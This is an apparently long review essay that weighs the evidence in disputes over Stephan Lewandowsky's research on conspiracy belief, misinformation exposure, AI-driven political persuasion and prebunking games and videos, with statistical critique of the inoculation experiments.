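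For *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (2013), the same three researchers ran a second survey, hiring a company to recruit a representative sample of Americans instead of using blogs. Dixon and Jones (2015), in *Conspiracist ideation as a predictor of climate-science rejection*, reanalyzed both datasets and concluded that neither supported a link between conspiracy belief and rejection of climate science. They argued that the original models assumed straight-line relationships where the data showed curves. They dismissed the blog survey because its sample was so lopsided. In the second survey, the simple correlation lost statistical significance when they dropped 35 people who had answered "neutral" to every relevant question. The association also disappeared when they predicted conspiracy belief from climate views instead of the reverse.

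Lewandowsky summarized his team's rejoinder in *The robust relationship between conspiracist cognition and rejection of (climate) science*, a post on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World. He accepted that the blog sample was skewed but said his method could cope with it. He also objected that simple correlations understate a relationship when the questions measure attitudes imperfectly, and that analysts should not drop people after looking at the data. Both objections are sound. He is less convincing when he rejects reversing the regression to predict conspiracist belief from climate views, on the grounds that no theory predicts that climate views would cause belief in unrelated conspiracies. In a straight-line regression of one variable on another, swapping the variables does not change statistical significance. A result that depends on the direction therefore suggests that the relationship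 is curved, as Dixon and Jones maintained, and his summary does not address this.

Both sides agree that conspiracy belief is only weakly linked to attitudes to climate science. It explains about 4 percent of the variation in those attitudes, while free-market belief explains more than 60 percent. Lewandowsky replies that small effects can matter across a whole society, as with lead exposure, which explains only about 1 percent of the variation in children's IQ. This is a good reason to study conspiracy belief, but it doesn't justify a headline that left out the much larger effect of free-market belief.

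### "Recursive Fury" and the red flags

Bloggers responded to the moon-landing paper with theories about how the researchers had erred or cheated. Lewandowsky and colleagues then studied those responses in "Recursive Fury" and classified many of them as conspiratorial thinking. Frontiers in Psychology published the study in March 2013 and retracted it a year later. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2014), said an investigation had found no academic or ethical problems but that the legal context was "insufficiently clear". Retraction Watch's *Recursive recursiveness* (2015) traces the study's history.

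The publisher gave a different explanation two weeks later. Zucca and Fenter (2014), in *Retraction of Recursive Fury*, wrote that the paper failed to protect the people it studied, because it described identifiable individuals in terms of "psychopathological characteristics". They denied that anyone had threatened the journal. In *Revisiting a Retraction*, Lewandowsky answered that Frontiers had only raised the risk of a defamation suit under English law, and that one complainant had publicly said he threatened the journal. His team had also submitted a replacement that paraphrased the bloggers' words so that a Google search could no longer find them, but Frontiers rejected it. The signed retraction notice supports Lewandowsky's account, and Retraction Watch also thought the publisher's later statement seemed to contradict the notice.

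Lewandowsky was right about the reason for the retraction, but the publisher's later objection has some merit. A psychologist who classifies named critics of his own paper as conspiracy theorists is a party to the dispute. The version published in another journal in 2015 handled this better by concealing identities and having volunteers who knew nothing about the dispute rate the material. They also found it highly conspiratorial.

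In 2016 Lewandowsky and the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop wrote a comment in *Nature*, "Don't let transparency damage science". They argued that hostile campaigners can misuse demands for data and online criticism, and proposed ten areas in which "red flags" might distinguish harassment from honest criticism. In *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science*, Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich complained that Lewandowsky and Bishop gave no evidence for how they chose the ten areas. They also objected to a comparison between critics of research on chronic fatigue syndrome and opponents of tobacco research, because the groups have very different interests.

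One red flag was working outside one's own field. Pearce and colleagues cite a dispute about surgical removal of the ovaries, in which patients commenting online described side effects that medical experts had played down, and the patients proved right. Lewandowsky himself welcomed the exchange about his surveys with Dixon and Jones, a physicist, as the kind of debate that advances a field. In a 2015 *Correction* to the second survey, he and his co-authors thanked a reader who had spotted implausible ages in the data. The correction did not change their conclusions, but it came from outside scrutiny that such a red flag might discourage.

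### How much people see

On June 6, 2024, *Nature* published both sides of the current argument. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), including Lewandowsky, called the fight against misinformation "urgently required". In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the behavioral evidence and concluded that most people see little misinformation. Their figures depend heavily on what researchers count and what total they compare it with.

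| What researchers counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to untrustworthy sources, Twitter, 2016 US campaign | Political links users saw | 6.7% |
| Visits to untrustworthy sites, US, around the 2016 election | Visits to news sites | 5.9% |
| Traffic to untrustworthy sites, four Western countries, 2017–2021 | All web traffic | 0.1–4.4% |
| Fake news sites, US | All media, including television | 0.1% |

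The same material can look alarming as a count but trivial as a percentage. Before the 2016 election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but they made up 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Budak and colleagues prefer the percentage, but small percentages can also mislead. The 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 drew 776.3 million views, or 0.04 percent of the quarter's total, which implies about 1.9 trillion views overall. Even 0.01 percent of that total would be more than 190 million views.

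Exposure to misinformation is very uneven, which averages don't show. During and just after the 2016 campaign, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious sites. On average, someone in that group saw about 400 times as many as someone outside it. Data on widely shared links also overstate how often people click on fake news. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0 percent of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5 percent in representative data. Lewandowsky's work on the links that members of Congress post is therefore little guide to what their followers read, though it is informative about the politicians themselves.

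Lewandowsky and his colleagues reply that these counts leave too much out. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, in *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, point out that a well-known Twitter study counted only websites known to publish fabricated stories. It missed true facts arranged to mislead, and false narratives that spread from those sites to mainstream news. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, say the prevalence of misinformation is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". This is probably true, but Lewandowsky cannot defend the concept of misinformation by citing Holocaust denial and fabricated election claims, then count slanted journalism when estimating how common it is.

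Budak and colleagues admit that the data have gaps. Most studies rate whole websites instead of individual articles, and researchers rarely see what people view inside phone apps. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Facebook spent only 13 percent of its moderation hours outside the United States in 2020, so exposure may well be higher elsewhere. They do not conclude that misinformation is harmless. They want platforms to focus on the small groups who consume the most of it, where they think violence is most likely to start, and they blame politicians and television for spreading falsehoods to much larger audiences.

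Budak and colleagues disagree more sharply with Lewandowsky's case against ranking algorithms. They describe an experiment in which researchers switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the algorithm, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. This counts against the assumption that less algorithmic ranking means less misinformation, though it does not show that every ranking system is harmless.

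### Symptom or cause

Dan Williams doubts that the small amount of misinformation people see does great harm. In Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022), he argues that people are fairly good at judging sources when they want the truth, but that partisans often want justifications for what they already believe, and media companies profit by supplying them. PsyPost's *new research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* quotes Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi, who call misinformation "largely a symptom of deeper problems" such as distrust of institutions. There is some evidence for this. When the right-wing network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users still wanted fringe content, and overall consumption shifted to similar sites.

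Tay and colleagues call the choice between symptom and cause a false one, because a symptom can have effects of its own. Distrust may lead someone to believe a false claim about a vaccine, and the claim may deepen the distrust. They compare distrust and misinformation to oxygen and a lit match, both of which a fire needs. They argue that if misinformation were only a symptom, removing all of it would change nothing. The logic is sound, but it refutes a stronger claim than the critics make. Altay and his co-authors say misinformation is "largely" a symptom, and Williams allows that propaganda sometimes dupes people. The preprint abstract of *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* also accepted that misinformation can be a symptom of social problems. The two sides still disagree about how large misinformation's own effect is.

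The most direct evidence comes from a 2021 trial by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, which Tay and colleagues cite. The researchers showed people in Britain and the United States five social media posts containing misinformation about COVID vaccines, before any were available. The share who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated fell by about 6 percentage points in each country, relative to a control group. Random assignment makes it clear that the posts caused the drop, but the researchers measured stated intentions immediately after people had read five such posts in a row, which is more than most people ordinarily see at once.

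Other researchers have looked for effects on behavior outside the laboratory. Tay and colleagues rely on a study of Fox News, whose channel number on American cable varies almost at random from place to place. People watch a channel more when its number is convenient, so the researchers could compare areas where viewing differed for reasons unrelated to politics. They found that greater viewing reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. This is good evidence about behavior, but it measures the effect of the whole channel, including its opinions and accurate reporting. It also fits the critics' view that television matters more than social media.

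van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviewed this literature for the American Psychological Association. Two of the seven authors regularly write with Lewandowsky. They describe an Italian study which found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine lowered childhood vaccination. Another study, of 166 countries, found that each one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation went with a fall of 2 percentage points in vaccination from year to year. That second result is only a correlation, since countries where disinformation is growing may have other troubles.

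Van der Linden and colleagues judge the effect of misinformation to be very large on beliefs, modest on attitudes and small on intentions. Few studies measure behavior directly. One meta-analysis found that people's conduct during the pandemic predicted their later conspiracy beliefs, as we would expect if Williams's account is right. The evidence shows that misinformation has some effect, but not that it is a main cause of vaccine refusal or political division.

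### The vaccine story that nobody flagged

In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published an estimate in *Science* of how much vaccine stories on Facebook reduced vaccination intentions, based on both exposure and effect per view. Watts also co-wrote the skeptical review in *Nature*. The three researchers measured how vaccine stories changed people's intentions in experiments with 18,725 participants, and used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced intentions more per view, but few people saw them. Allen and her co-authors estimated that unflagged stories encouraging doubt about vaccines had 46 times as much effect in total, lowering vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points per American Facebook user, compared with 0.05 for flagged stories.

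The best-known unflagged story was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline said a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination. The death was real and officials were investigating it, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine was responsible. According to figures in an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some of the five most-read vaccine stories on Facebook that quarter came from reputable outlets but had misleading headlines, and far more people saw them than saw all the flagged content combined.

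These results support the critics on obvious falsehoods, which reached few people and had little total effect. They also support Lewandowsky's view that misleading content matters, and they expose a weakness in the low exposure figures, because a list of untrustworthy websites would never include the *Chicago Tribune*. But his remedies are hard to apply to this kind of content. Fact-checkers can label a false claim, but they would have trouble justifying a label on an accurate report of a death under investigation, and a platform that suppressed the report would give critics a real example of censorship. A more careful headline would have been the better remedy. The estimate is also limited because Allen and her co-authors predicted intentions from experiments and did not observe who got vaccinated.

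### Persuasion by AI

The World Economic Forum's 2024 risk report ranked AI-powered misinformation as the most severe threat of the next two years, ahead of war. The Cato Institute's *misleading panic over misinformation* criticizes that ranking, while Lewandowsky and two colleagues cited the report with approval in their Scientific American piece. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already called such fears overblown in 2023. They argued that falsehoods were plentiful before generative AI and that demand limits how much misinformation people consume more than supply does. They also doubted that personalized messages would make much difference, because earlier research had found only small effects from targeted political advertising.

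Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Lewandowsky studied personalized political ads in a 2024 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. In two of their four studies, people found ads more persuasive when the ads suited their personality. The other two showed that ChatGPT could automatically produce such ads and that software could check them, so a campaign could tailor ads to very large numbers of people at little cost. Simchon and colleagues warned of a "manipulation machine". But participants rated how persuasive the ads seemed, and the studies did not show that the ads changed anyone's vote. In another 2024 experiment, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than its untailored messages.

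Two large studies from December 2025 changed the argument by measuring how much AI chatbots can shift political views. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive, while personalization added much less. The models persuaded best when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and that chatbots in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by about 10 points.

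Simon and his co-authors were largely right about personalization, but newer experiments show that conversation with an AI can change political attitudes without it. Lewandowsky had good reason to worry about AI persuasion, although his own study focused on personalization, which now looks like the less important mechanism. The newer experiments used models that are now at least a year old, and they recruited people to have a political conversation. To estimate the harm outside an experiment, researchers would need to know how many voters choose to have such conversations and what the chatbots tell them. Counts of website visits and social media posts cannot provide either.

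## Whether prebunking works: the experiments

Lewandowsky recommends prebunking as an alternative to removing content because it leaves every post online. The main objection is that people who learn to watch for deception may start to distrust true news too. Since 2023, researchers have argued over what the existing experiments show about this.

### What the games and videos teach

Prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. Like a vaccine made from a weakened virus, a prebunking treatment exposes people to a weakened piece of misinformation. The treatment first warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a harmless example and explains what is wrong with it. Early versions protected people against arguments on a single subject. Newer ones teach people to recognize manipulation techniques used in many subjects,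 which avoids having to establish the facts behind every claim.

Roozenbeek and van der Linden's online game, Bad News, takes about 15 minutes. The player becomes a producer of fake news who has to gain followers without losing all credibility. They earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarizing groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. People have played the game more than a million times. The UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization support Go Viral!, a five-minute version about COVID.

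In 2021 Lewandowsky wrote a review of inoculation research with van der Linden, and he and Yesilada tested videos that warned people about Islamist and Islamophobic disinformation. He also co-authored the main experiments on short prebunking videos and two field studies on Twitter, and he and his colleagues answered the critics with a meta-analysis. He therefore shares responsibility for the general claim that inoculation works. He did not make either game, so the evidence against Bad News bears most directly on his co-authors' work.

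### The video experiments

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five 90-second videos that they had made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Each video explained one manipulation technique and illustrated it with a silly example, such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or a control video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in either a version that used the technique or a neutral version of similar length and content.

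The team defined discernment as the difference between a person's average ratings of the manipulative and neutral posts. They reported the videos' effect as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d of 0.5, the average person who saw a video did better than about 69 percent of the control group.

| Technique | Recognizing the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
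|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Viewers became much better at recognizing a technique, but their judgments about trust and sharing improved far less. A repeat of the emotional-language experiment a year later produced somewhat larger effects on all three measures. These results show that people can learn to spot a technique. They don't show that people can tell true claims from false ones, because the manipulative posts did not have to be false. How much spotting a technique helps with that depends on how reliably manipulative language indicates that a claim is false.

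The team also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of seeing an ad, some viewers got one multiple-choice question about which technique a headline used. A comparison group with similar demographics answered the same questions without seeing the ads. Across 22,632 answers, recognition was about 5 percent higher among the viewers. The effect on Cohen's h, a similar measure for proportions, was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. It ranged by headline from 0.21 for a false choice between improving schools and fighting crime to 0.01 for a heartwarming story about an airline.

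At about five cents a view, even a small effect might be worth paying for. But every headline in the YouTube questions contained a manipulation technique. Someone who had just watched a video about false dichotomies might have picked "false dichotomy" for any headline, and the researchers had no neutral headlines with which to detect this.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

The standard way of handling this problem is signal detection theory, which Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who called every blip a plane would never miss one but would raise many false alarms. The theory therefore distinguishes how well an observer can tell planes from static (discrimination) and how readily they say "plane" in general (response bias).

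For news, let H be the share of true items that people call true, and F the share of false items that they call true. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling true items from false ones. A positive c means that they lean towards calling items false, and a negative c means that they lean towards calling them true.

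Suppose that a prebunking game has the following effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True items called true (H) | 70% | 55% |
| False items called true (F) | 30% | 18% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | 0.39 |

Belief in the false items fell by 12 points, but belief in the true items fell as well, and d′, which measures how well players tell true items from false ones, hardly changed. The players only became more suspicious, so a researcher who looked only at the false items would mistakenly report a success.

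That could do harm because most news is true. If 50 of every 1,000 items are false, these players would believe 6 fewer false items after the game and reject about 142 more true ones. People already lean toward doubt without any training. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined data from 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people tell true news from false quite well, but disbelieve true news more often than they believe false news. Believing a false item can do more harm than doubting a true one, but training that makes people doubt more true news needs a large benefit to justify it.

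Comparing average ratings of true and false items does not fully solve the problem. Suppose people call 95 percent of true items true, because the stories are famous, and 50 percent of false ones. If they simply become more suspicious of everything, those figures might fall to 87 and 31 percent. The gap would widen from 45 points to 56, which looks like better judgment, but d′ would still be about 1.6. The video experiments also measured discernment as a gap between averages, but this error was less likely because none of their posts was a famous true story.

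### The evidence against Bad News

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection theory to five published papers on the games Go Viral! and Bad News. Participants had rated headlines on a seven-point scale, so the two researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

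They then compared eight groups who had played one of the games with five control groups who had played Tetris or no game. The figures below are changes from before to after, in Cohen's d.

| | Game groups | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Bias towards "false" | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

The increase in suspicion is clear. The paper's title goes too far in claiming that the games do not improve discrimination. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either side of the 0.08 estimate, so the games could have modestly improved discrimination or slightly worsened it. There were too few control groups to tell.

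Their criticism of the test items is more persuasive. In the largest study, 13,564 players rated the same five headlines before and after playing Bad News, and the area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The two true headlines came from major news events, and the researchers had written the three false ones. Players were already nearly certain about the true headlines, so new suspicion would mostly have affected their ratings of the ambiguous false ones. Maertens (2020) describes another experiment, in which players' average rating of true news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 out of 7. In a footnote, Maertens calls the true-news measure unreliable because it used so few items. That caution is fair, but it applies equally when such a measure shows no harm.

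Other teams then collected new data. Graham and colleagues (2023) tested the game Bad News on 353 Canadian undergraduates and included a control group. The game made players more inclined to call items false but did not significantly improve their ability to tell true items from false ones.

The clearest evidence for the game came from India, where Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people and found that they were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing (d = 0.45). But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no improvement. Participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, so an easier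 second set cannot by itself explain why the two studies differ. The new sample was too small to detect a very slight effect, and the researchers kept the original test, which had only two true and six false headlines.

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues tested the game Bad News with a larger set of true and false items that had circulated online. Playing it neither improved people's ability to tell true items from false ones nor made them more suspicious. Both the benefit that the game's makers report and the harm that critics warn of may therefore depend partly on small sets of headlines that researchers wrote.

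### The reply and why the two sides disagree

Lewandowsky and van der Linden answered with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They report that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither made people more inclined to call everything false. According to Stafford, the paper concludes that inoculation can be used widely "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust".

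To its credit, the reply adopts the critics' method. It draws on 33 experiments, while the earlier reanalysis covered eight game groups. But Stafford points out that all 33 come from the proponents' extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fakes that are unrealistically easy to recognize, adding more of them will not remove it. Stafford still moved towards thinking that inoculation works. The objection also applies to the 2023 reanalysis, which used the same group's data, but not to the new experiments by Graham's and Seabrooke's teams.

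Several differences could explain the conflicting results. The reply covers videos as well as games, and the video experiments showed people roughly equal numbers of manipulative and neutral posts. Most of the Bad News studies tested players before and after the game on far more false items than true ones. Players could have noticed during the first test that most items were false and judged the items in the second test more harshly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham raise this possibility themselves, but it cannot explain the result for Go Viral!, whose test had equal numbers of true and false items. The videos cannot account for the whole disagreement either, because Simchon and colleagues report that games also improved discrimination.

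The statistical models also differ. The critics calculated a separate discrimination score for each person. With two true and three false headlines, that score depends on only six comparisons, so it is very noisy and can hide a small improvement. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects in all the experiments together and can detect smaller ones. This difference could explain why the two analyses disagree about discrimination, because the critics' data never ruled out a small gain. It is a weaker explanation for their disagreement about suspicion, because the critics measured a sizable increase.

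Other summaries of the evidence also conflict. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, reported better discernment across a mix of treatments. However, only 12 of its 42 studies reported how well people distinguished credible from false information, while 31 reported how credible people found misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues add that in the studies the meta-analysis shares with the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Simchon and colleagues. It found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter in their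 judgments but no better at telling true from false information, while paying them for correct answers did make them better at it.

Pfänder and Altay are preparing another meta-analysis. Their June 2025 presentation, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, covers 13 experiments on labels, media literacy and similar measures, and concludes that it is not yet clear how effective such measures are. None of the experiments tested inoculation.

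Lewandowsky's side has a reasonable case, on present evidence, that inoculation can make people slightly better at telling misinformation from reliable information, especially with videos and for the techniques they teach. But the assurance that it doesn't make people generally distrustful goes too far, because a meta-analysis of one group's experiments cannot cancel contrary results from independent studies. Graham's team found a general loss of trust after people played the game Bad News, and Stafford cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues in which several well-known interventions made people more skeptical without making them more discerning.

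### Teaching people to recognize true news

Bad News spends little time on what reliable news looks like, and some of the warning signs it teaches are also common in good journalism. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found a negative tone in 52 percent of 141,208 COVID headlines from reputable outlets. A player who has learned to distrust emotional language would have reason to doubt many of them.

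Leder and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this by adding exercises that told players whether they had judged items correctly. Discrimination improved slightly, mainly because players got better at recognizing real news. Seabrooke and colleagues list one experiment with 2,558 people in which discrimination rose by d = 0.06 with feedback and fell by 0.05 without it. Players who received feedback also became less suspicious than those who only played the game. In a later experiment with 882 people, discrimination rose by 0.19 while suspicion fell slightly.

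The critics have developed a rival treatment that leaves out the list of techniques. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues showed people labeled examples of true and false headlines, then asked them to classify more and immediately told them whether they were right. They ran three experiments with 1,135 people in total. The first found weak evidence that the training improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The effect was smaller in the second, which added badges for good performance. The third put the hardest headlines first and found strong evidence of improvement. Results from both approaches suggest that practice with true news matters.

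### How long the effects last

Most studies test people immediately, including 35 of the 42 in the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues. In the YouTube experiment, half of the viewers answered within 18.4 hours of seeing the ad. One experiment on Bad News followed players for longer and found that the effect was negligible after nine weeks unless players took repeated tests in the meantime. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed its data and found that the game had not improved discrimination, so the effect that faded was increased suspicion.

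The effect of the video on emotional language may wear off much faster. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025), which Lewandowsky co-wrote, cites earlier research in which the effect declined within 48 hours. A public campaign would therefore have to repeat the lesson often, and the low price per view is a poor guide to the cost of lasting protection.

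### Whether people behave differently

People can recognize manipulation more easily when a researcher asks about it than when they are scrolling. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) put 2,430 people in Britain on a simulated platform with real misinformation posts. Inoculation reduced engagement with those posts more than labels marking them as false did. This is encouraging, though people may have engaged less because they judged the posts better or because they became more cautious in general.

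Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, obtained a less favorable result with Roozenbeek's emotional-language video. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and watched the video or a control partway through. In two of the experiments the feed contained real tweets, and the video had no meaningful effect on what people liked or shared. It also failed to reduce sharing when the feed contained a mix of invented posts covering all five techniques. It reduced sharing only when every manipulative post in the feed used emotional language, with an effect size (d) of 0.16, close to the 0.21 in the original study.

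Wang and colleagues conclude that people struggle to apply the lesson when nothing prompts them to. The experiments support this for emotional posts, but the researchers did not measure whether the real tweets were true. Sharing an angry but accurate tweet is not a mistake, so the result does not directly show that the video fails to protect people from false claims.

Lewandowsky and his co-authors looked for changes in behavior on Twitter itself. They assembled 967,640 accounts, mostly followers of people whose tweets other users had flagged as misleading, and ran two advertising campaigns with either the emotional-language video or a control video. They expected those who saw the prebunking video to post and share less negative material and fewer links to unreliable sites, but neither happened. In the first campaign, about 0.47 percent of each group's links went to unreliable sites.

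Roozenbeek and colleagues mostly attribute the null result to how Twitter delivered the ads, because only about 7.5 percent of the intended audience could have seen a video and the researchers did not know which accounts those were. This is plausible, since even if everyone who saw the video had shared 10 percent fewer unreliable links, the total for the whole group would have fallen by less than 1 percent. The study therefore cannot show that the video fails, but Lewandowsky still lacks evidence that it changes what people share on a real platform. His team reports the null result openly and warns that they could have obtained significant effects in either direction by choosing a different number of hours to analyze.
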